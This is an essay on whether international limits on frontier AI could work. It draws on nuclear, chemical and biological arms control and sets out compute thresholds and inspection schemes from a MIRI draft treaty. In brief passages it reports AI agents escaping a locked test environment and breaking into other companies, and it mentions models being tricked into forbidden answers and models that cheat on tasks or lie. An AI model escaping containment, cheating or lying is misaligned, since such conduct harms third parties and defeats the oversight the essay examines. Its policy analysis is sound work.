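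Governments could not separate peaceful spacecraft from anti-satellite weapons. In 1967 they banned nuclear weapons in orbit, confident that they could recognise one. But three later rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators, for example, wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

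Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers, but they explain the missile agreements differently. The earlier paper attributes the agreements to better spy satellites. The later one says the missiles had become easier to recognise, and cites a 1971 American intelligence estimate describing the physical differences. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more. If the later paper is right, governments could make a technology easier to control by changing how it is built and housed.

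### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear technology would have avoided the need to tell peaceful plants from military ones. In March 1946, a group of advisers to the US government, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could never be enough. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which set out their plan, proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for a bomb. A national enrichment plant would therefore have broken the rules, whatever its stated purpose. Countries could still operate power stations, using fuel that the advisers wrongly believed nobody could turn into weapons.

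The authority would have spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that nobody proposed anything as radical for any other weapon of the time. They attribute the support for this plan to the shock of the bomb, the recent war and the prestige of the scientists.

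The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the UN on 14 June 1946, telling delegates, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). The original report had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in its history of the plan. Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, without any great power being able to veto the punishment. His plan would also have returned uranium mining to private companies, made a survey of Soviet resources the first step, and had the United States hand over its own bombs only at the end.

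Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its research and uranium supplies, and that under the plan it would have to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban atomic bombs and destroy them all within three months of a treaty taking effect, which the United States would not accept either. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

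Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. The dilemma Coe and Vaynman describe was also severe, because inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have succeeded, although they concede that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

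The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. Industry profits had little to do with the failure of international control, because nobody was selling nuclear power yet.

### Reactors in return for inspections

In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons within four years. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and expect help with it. The five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate about disarmament.

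This treaty asked much less of the superpowers than the Baruch Plan had. By the 1960s each could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. According to a RAND study that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* discusses, the treaty became possible only once they had reached that point.

Vaynman and Volpe think other countries accepted inspections because nuclear technology has few uses. An inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology. They also saw a benefit in inspections, which would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

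Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, work much like auditors. A plant's operator records how much nuclear material it had at the start of a period, adds what arrived, subtracts what left, and then measures what is there. The difference between the calculated and measured amounts is called "material unaccounted for".

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly enough to make a bomb. It sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also aims to detect the loss in time for governments to react, which means within about a month for material that is almost ready for use in a weapon.

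Accounting works well for reactors, where inspectors can count fuel rods, but less well for plants that handle material in liquids and powders. A large reprocessing plant, which recovers plutonium from spent fuel, might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai plant had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than expected, and later recalculated the gap as 59 kilograms. Nobody seriously suspected theft, but inspectors couldn't rule it out from the figures alone. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, tamper-proof seals and surprise visits.

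None of this helps with material that a government never declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret bomb programme, partly in buildings at a site they had regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take swabs for traces of nuclear material. Most NPT members have accepted it.

Exporting countries added their own controls. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on common conditions for sales, so that buyers could not shop around for the least demanding seller. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan evaded these controls with a smuggling network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

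Only three of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons acquired them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea did, but in 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium samples did not match its declaration. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Libya also broke the rules but abandoned its programme. Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. South Africa dismantled its bombs and then joined the treaty.

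That record is much better than Kennedy feared, but the treaty isn't the only reason. Many countries that could have built a bomb, such as Japan and West Germany, were under American protection, so they had less need of one. Bombs are also expensive, and making the material for them is the hardest step, which gave inspectors and exporters something physical to control.

The IAEA still does not inspect all countries equally. It checked nuclear material in 190 countries in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states it checked only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements.

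### Chemical weapons and the companies that helped to ban them

Chemical companies make thousands of products, some of which are one or two steps from a weapon. Thiodiglycol is used in ink but can be turned into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous and commercially useful they are.

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful uses | Main rule |
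|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Almost none | A country may have at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and medicine |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | Companies report plants that handle more than 1 tonne a year; inspectors visit those above 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Companies report plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year; inspectors may visit those above 200 tonnes |

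Some of the more toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 have lower thresholds. Inspectors can also visit large plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of those plants could switch to making weapons. The thresholds spare small businesses and let inspectors concentrate on factories that could supply an army.

The treaty also protects trade secrets. A company can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, and inspectors can set their instruments to report only chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that, like the sensor at the missile factory, they reveal only what the inspection needs to establish.

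Many of these protections came from the industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large American producers, advised negotiators for more than a decade and helped to organise trial inspections at working plants. Its members did not sell chemical weapons and disliked being linked to them. They also expected some kind of treaty and wanted one they could accept.

By 1997 the companies also had a commercial reason to support the treaty. It required members to get a guarantee of peaceful use before exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, and from 2000 it banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with them. The association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. As with CFCs, restrictions on trade with non-members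 gave a large exporter a reason to join, but here the companies gave up almost nothing they sold.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all of their roughly 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States finished last, in 2023. The known cheating was by governments rather than chemical companies. Syria's government used sarin after joining in 2013, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. The US Congress also weakened the rules at home by letting the president refuse an inspection on security grounds.

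Armies often refrained from using gas long before anyone could inspect a factory. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain did not use it on each other's forces, while Japan used it against China, which had no gas of its own. In an excerpt that AI Safety Fundamentals reprints, the defence analyst Paul Scharre attributes this restraint to fear of retaliation and to how simple a ban on all gas was. The convention may therefore have succeeded partly because many generals no longer thought they needed the weapon.

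### Biological weapons and the inspections that never came

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons outright but has no inspectors. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, and many officials doubted that germs would be much use in battle.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

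In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have required countries to report relevant laboratories and factories and to accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and a visitor could carry away a sample of the microbe on a swab. Russian officials had also visited Pfizer sites in the United States in 1994 under a separate agreement, and the industry thought those visits had gone badly and did not want more like them.

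US government officials also argued that visits would not catch cheats, because a weapons laboratory can be small and its staff can clean it quickly. They feared that visits would expose American research on defences against germ weapons, and they thought some countries wanted to use the protocol to weaken export controls. Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory, both for defensive research. Inspectors could easily have mistaken either for part of a weapons programme.

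The drug industry was probably not the deciding factor, because Britain, Germany and Switzerland also had large drug companies and their governments supported the protocol. But no American industry pressed for the protocol the way chemical companies had pressed for the chemical weapons treaty, and drug companies faced no loss of exports if their country stayed out.

Vaynman and Volpe's two properties don't explain why chemical weapons got inspections and biological weapons did not. Vaynman and Volpe score modern biology and chemistry the same on both: military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and there are few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet they place biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it. Quantity is a more convincing explanation. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, so inspectors can ignore small plants. But anyone with a vial of anthrax can grow more in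 weeks, so a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary laboratories would also exempt dangerous ones.

### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. The same model can help plan deliveries or air strikes, and an outsider can't tell which without examining it closely. Companies and armies are also adopting AI for so many purposes that a close examination could reveal almost anything about them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate what countries do with AI instead of who has it, but admit that others would then discover a violation only after the damage. That would be too late if, as some people fear, nobody could control a superintelligence.

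But Vaynman and Volpe's forecast goes beyond their data. They left out technologies that only serve as parts of weapons or improve them, such as microprocessors. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone, and governments have never limited them by treaty. But they point out that governments had little to gain from such treaties. The lack of earlier treaties on computing is therefore weak evidence about what governments would do if they feared a catastrophe.

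The forecast also assumes that governments want to restrict military AI and leave civilian AI alone. A limit on all frontier AI would not require inspectors to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban without inspectors, but everyone would have lost their cars and lorries. A limit on frontier AI would likewise be easier to check than a ban on military AI but would cost much more in lost business. Inspectors would still need to enter data centres full of commercial secrets, unless they could measure compute without seeing what it was for.

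### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Many proposals for AI borrow from nuclear treaties, including an "IAEA for AI" and controls on AI chips modelled on those for uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear governance. They argue that the two technologies are comparable because both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. Some also describe advanced chips as a chokepoint, like enriched uranium.

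Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology, while a nuclear weapon is a specific device. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes, and AI changes faster than international institutions usually can. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules. Even the comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Chips can't be detected by radiation, and an existing model, unlike plutonium, can be copied, which chip controls can't prevent.

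According to the review, the comparison is useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it provides concepts, warns of mistakes and makes ambitious proposals thinkable. That seems right for the Baruch Plan, which suggests that a rival will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. But this is a modest defence, because the comparison can provide good warnings without supporting a proposal for an IAEA for AI. That proposal needs the two technologies to be alike in the ways that let inspectors do their work.

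Zaidi and Dafoe also see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. Nuclear arsenals do have such a point, because more bombs add little to a country's security once it can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack. The superpowers agreed on the NPT when neither could gain much from a larger arsenal, and governments competing over AI may never reach a similar point.

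## What could take the place of the most advanced AI?

Refrigerator makers could give up CFCs because another gas kept food just as cold. Governments would find it easier to limit frontier AI if something else gave users and investors most of what they want from it.

A substitute of that kind reduces demand for the restricted product, whereas a workaround defeats the rule by letting a producer reach the restricted result without the input that the rule controls. If governments capped training compute, a way to train an equally dangerous model under the cap would be a workaround. One invention can be both. A method that makes small models more capable gives customers a better legal product, but it also helps anyone who wants to build something dangerous with little compute.

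### The money at stake

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its profit was $65.3 billion, and it expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

Much of that money comes from a few very large customers. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter and plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026. Analysts at TrendForce, who also count Oracle and four Chinese companies, expect spending of $957 billion this year and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Some of this pays for warehouses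 and ordinary cloud computing, but AI accounts for most of the growth. Roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market and a third of American wealth now depend on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compared the AI industry with the CFC industry, which the Montreal Protocol closed down. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the CFC market at around $10 billion and the value of Nvidia's shares at $4 trillion, and guessed that the AI industry was about one and a half orders of magnitude larger, or some 30 times. But the $10 billion is what customers spent in a year, while the $4 trillion reflects all the future profits that investors expect from Nvidia, so the ratio between them, 400, is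 a poor measure of how much larger the AI industry is.

Yearly figures make a fairer comparison. At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data-centre equipment a year, or 43 times Scher's figure of $10 billion for CFCs. American consumer prices have nearly tripled since 1987, which lowers the ratio to about 15. But $10 billion looks too high for the chemicals alone. In 1987 DuPont earned about $600 million from CFCs, 2 per cent of its revenue of about $30 billion. If it had a quarter of the world market, worldwide sales were about $2.4 billion, and Nvidia's data-centre business is about 60 times as large after inflation. Nvidia also depends far more on data centres, which bring in 93 per cent of its revenue, than DuPont did on CFCs.

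How much of this a limit would destroy depends on what companies could still sell.

### Keeping today's models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more compute than the cap allows.

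Customers would keep everything they have now, and the service would probably get cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold.

The companies that already own the best models would benefit most, because no newcomer could legally train a rival. Their competition would come from open-weight models that are already public, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. These products can plainly compete, since people already pay for them. Investors would lose more than customers, because they have funded models that nobody has built yet. Cloud companies plan to raise their spending by 60 per cent next year, which suggests that they expect AI to keep improving.

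This option may not stay open for long. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control every small cluster that could run it. In August 2025, Scher knew of no such model. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Governments might therefore decide that some of the newest models are already too risky to leave in use.

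### Narrower tools

Specialised AI systems can be extremely good at one task without being able to do others. A model that forecasts the weather, for example, cannot also plan a cyberattack. Most specialised systems also take far less compute than a frontier model. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that most AI models for science come from universities and governments, while companies dominate general-purpose AI. Industry does lead in weather and climate models, but the overall pattern suggests that specialised models are often more valuable to the scientists who use them than to anyone who might sell them.

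The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would allow a wider range of products. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is highly capable but narrow. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. Aguirre's "Tool AI" could have one of the three features, or two with great care.

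People would make the important decisions themselves. The developers of a tool that acted alone would have to state its probability of failure and justify the number, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. Ideally they would also prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always switch the tool off. So far developers can prove only simple properties of short programs.

The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* claims that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. Companies would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised, and would still need huge numbers of chips. Aguirre does not estimate how much revenue would survive. In March 2025 the essay could describe most AI systems as leaving key decisions to people. By June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. A strict version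 of Tool AI might therefore take away products that customers already rely on, and the loss grows as customers hand over more work.

### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wants to build AI that is intelligent but has no goals. LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, is designing a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that an agent needs intelligence, goals and some means of acting. Their design is meant to be intelligent, with limited goals and limited means of acting.

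Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out steps for building an AI predictor. Software first rewrites the training data to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The model then learns to explain why people make the claims they do, instead of imitating them. Training rewards the model only for explaining a fixed set of data, not for what happens after it answers, so training gives it no reason to manipulate anyone. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the harm the answer could cause and withholds it if the estimate is too high.

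Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous model. Serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, which very few of the possible models would give, and nothing in training makes those models more likely. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, and the rewriting step exists only as a list of requirements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions, but there is no evidence yet that the full system could compete with a frontier model.

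LawZero expects researchers to use Scientist AI to generate hypotheses, and AI companies to use it to block harmful actions by their own models. The first use might replace some frontier AI. The second would make frontier AI safer to buy, which would increase demand for it. Developers could also build Scientist AI into an agent, and LawZero is working on such extensions. LawZero (2026) announced that in September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the work, which is less than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invest in four hours.

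Governments could also let developers continue if their safeguards pass tests. That would preserve nearly all the value of the most advanced AI, and today's developers would still receive it. Like requiring stronger oil tankers, this approach depends on a safe version of the product. The MIRI draft treaty gives reasons to doubt that one exists: users can fairly easily trick models into giving forbidden answers, and some models cheat on tasks or lie even though their developers try to prevent it. Barnett notes that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same monitoring as halting it, so governments that began with safety tests could tighten the rules later.

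### When autonomy is the product

These alternatives work only for buyers who want a particular result, such as working software or a new drug. A company that wants to automate a whole department, or a government that wants a million tireless analysts, is paying for general, autonomous ability, which a narrower system cannot provide.

AI that can do AI research may be the most tempting kind to build. Barnett expects strong incentives to build it despite the risks, partly because it looks less dangerous than a model that could cause a disaster directly. Armies are also unlikely to accept less advanced AI if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that great powers give up potent weapons only when they have a substitute.

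Scher replies that a superintelligence nobody can control is worth nothing to its owner, because it would kill everyone, including the people who built it. Aguirre likewise thinks that the race between the United States and China will decide which of them superintelligence "gets first". If they are right, no government needs a substitute for superintelligence.

That reply works only for governments that accept the danger, and it applies only to superintelligence. Some systems more capable than today's models but short of superintelligence would probably be enormously profitable and still controllable. Nobody knows where the dangerous level begins, so a cautious cap would also forbid many of these systems, and the reply includes no substitute for the people who would have bought them.

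### How fast a compute cap would loosen

Developers can reach the same ability with less compute by improving their algorithms or training data. In February 2026 Anson Ho estimated in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about tenfold, but its individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and it describes its method as quite unreliable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three- or fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its much higher estimate on a subjective weighting of the data.

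Suppose that training one of today's best models takes 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long research at various speeds would take to bring the compute needed to train an equally capable model below each of the two thresholds in the MIRI draft.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough (allowed with approval) | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough (no approval needed) |
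|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips, which are commonly used for AI, outside monitored data centres. If each performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, 16 of them would take two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP and a week to complete one of 10^22. At Ho's central estimate, a small company could therefore train the equivalent of today's best models in a week by the end of 2030.

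Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation requires a capable existing model, and a rule that keeps today's models in use would leave such models available. But it mostly helps weaker developers catch up and does much less to improve the best models.

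More efficient chips make the permitted amount of compute cheaper and let people run an existing model for longer on each problem, which can improve its answers. They do not directly loosen a cap on compute, since a faster chip performs the same number of operations in less time. Developers might also spread one large training run across many small clusters, each of which is legal.

A cap on the size of training runs could slow some of these workarounds. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in larger training runs. One was the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In the paper's experiments, an older design needed 6.3 times as much compute as a transformer in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much in a run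 of 3 × 10^16. If most progress works this way, it depends on ever larger runs, which a cap would forbid.

But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the analysis extrapolates the results to runs 100,000 times as large. Ho also observes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. The cap might slow progress without coming close to stopping it.

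The MIRI draft therefore restricts research on AI algorithms as well as training. Barnett thinks any restraint that lasts more than a few months would need some limits on this research. Such limits are much harder to enforce than limits on chips, and they extend the ban from a few giant companies to ordinary researchers, including some who want to improve small, legal models.

### Would a pause store up a jump?

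If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, developers could use all the improvements as soon as the pause ended. AI might then advance faster than it would have without the pause, and safety researchers would have less time to study each new model.

If a pause lasted two years and the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, developers would have almost seven times as much compute at the end. If the compute needed for a given ability also fell tenfold each year, the combined effect would be like having nearly 700 times as much. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that being unable to test ideas in large runs wouldn't set researchers back.

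There is little historical evidence of such jumps. Among several hundred graphs of progress in past technologies, the closest match is the land speed record. Drivers stopped breaking it in 1939 because of the war and made little progress until 1963, when they began to use jet engines. Engineers had developed these for military aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to its earlier trend. Drinking did not obviously surge after American Prohibition ended, and people drank less than they had before it began.

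Governments rarely lift a ban completely. For example, safety rules replaced the moratorium on splicing DNA. A ban also leads investors and researchers to move to other fields, and suppliers stop improving an input that fewer people want. Jet engines kept improving because air forces wanted them, but a ban on AI development could slow the improvement of AI chips, because AI developers are their main customers.

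That last reason is weaker if governments let companies keep selling today's models. Data centres would still buy better chips, so the jump after the pause would be larger. Allowing these sales would therefore make a limit affordable but riskier to end. Governments could reduce this risk by raising the cap a little at a time, if they could still agree on each step.

### The costs of waiting

Opponents of restraint point to patients who would die waiting for cures that advanced AI might have found. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer with Tool AI and calls this "a real cost", but argues that almost everyone can still have the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. That is true of humanity as a whole, but patients who die during the delay would never receive those benefits.

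The disagreement depends largely on how much a delay would lower the risk of human extinction. As a rough calculation, suppose that advanced AI would prevent a third of the world's 60 million or so deaths a year, which is very optimistic. A ten-year delay would then lead to 200 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1 per cent should therefore reject the delay even if it removed the risk entirely, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent should accept the delay if it removed more than a quarter of the risk. The case for waiting is stronger if we count future generations, or the cures that today's AI will help to find anyway, and weaker if we doubt that anyone would use the time to make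 AI safer.

The economic cost depends partly on who would be allowed to experiment. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that breakthroughs come from many people trying different ideas, and that central control works only for improving what already exists. Frey contrasts Silicon Valley with Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's planned centre for electronics. Frey also warns that established companies lobby for licensing rules that keep newcomers out. Licensing frontier AI would give them that opportunity, and the licensed firms might gain enormous power.

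Aguirre replies that unrestricted development would concentrate power even more, in whichever company or government first controlled an AI that could replace most workers. Publishing models openly would not necessarily prevent this, since free operating systems have not ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. Aguirre would prefer public or nonprofit developers, payments to the people whose work AI learns from, and public ownership of shares in AI companies. A cap alone would not bring about any of these, and the largest companies would probably resist them.

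Licensing lets officials decide who may build the most powerful systems, whereas a universal cap would stop everyone from building them. But a cap would protect companies whose existing models exceed it, and somebody would have to enforce the limits on research. Barnett suggests that officials could keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. A government could abuse that power. The MIRI draft concedes that its treaty would create some openings for authoritarian rule, but says the present course creates more.

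## Could limits on AI development be checked?

A government that had agreed to limit frontier AI would want to know where its rivals' AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether any are undeclared. Sales records and satellite images can help a great deal in locating chips. To learn what the chips are being used for, inspectors have to enter the data centre or trust a device that is already there. Undeclared chips are the hardest problem, because inspectors can't be sure that they haven't missed any.

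### Why most proposals start with chips

Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their own but rely on the factories of TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make them. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors that go into AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. In 2025 probably only two or three factories could run the process used to make most AI chips. These factories print the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and two or three companies dominate that market.

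China is building its own supply chain for AI chips. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them without ASML's most advanced machines, which export controls bar from China. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is far fewer than Nvidia makes, but enough for at least two frontier training runs, so monitoring TSMC alone would leave a large gap.

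Big clusters are also easy to notice because they use so much power. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that including the rest of the server and the cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, which is more power than 100,000 American homes use.

### What the MIRI draft would require

The United States and China would run the treaty through a joint council, and a technical body would handle the daily work. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster on its territory with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast connection, or work together on a task. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

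Each government would then hand over a register of its clusters, with the location, type and number of the chips and any serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Under the treaty, members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, a restriction much like the one on trade in CFCs. TSMC's location complicates this, because China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

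Suppose a company wanted to train a new model with 10^23 FLOP, which is above the level that needs approval but below the treaty's cap of 10^24. Its government would report the run in advance and give the technical body access to all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only training methods from an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars, even above the cap.

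Requiring both governments to approve each run makes it hard for either to favour its own companies, but it also lets either one delay the other's industry by refusing every request.

A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the main cap. Many were open-weight, so governments could no longer stop people from using them, but could try to limit how much people improved them.

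At declared data centres, inspectors could use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. If they still couldn't tell whether the chips were being used for something forbidden, the owner would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

The limits on research would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train them across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and let the rest continue under supervision. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview them, encourage whistleblowers, and look for unfamiliar methods in the code of approved training runs.

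### How long would 16 chips take?

The 16 H100s that anyone could keep unregistered cost about $500,000 in 2025. The estimate that they would need two years to reach the cap comes from a simple formula:

total operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its maximum speed that a chip achieves in practice, and the draft assumes it is 50 per cent. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them at half speed perform about 7.9 × 10^15 a second and would need 126 million seconds, or four years, to reach 10^24 operations. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the chips run twice as fast and would need two years. The draft uses the 8-bit figure.

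Two years is long enough to deter most people. But an unregistered cluster of the same 16 chips could exceed the cap on further training of existing models, 10^23 operations, after only 73 days.

The table extends the 8-bit calculation to larger clusters. The last column gives the draft's 2025 judgement of how easily governments could find clusters of each size. The table uses 10^26 FLOP as the compute needed to train one of today's best models.

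| H100s | Power needed | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Ease of finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
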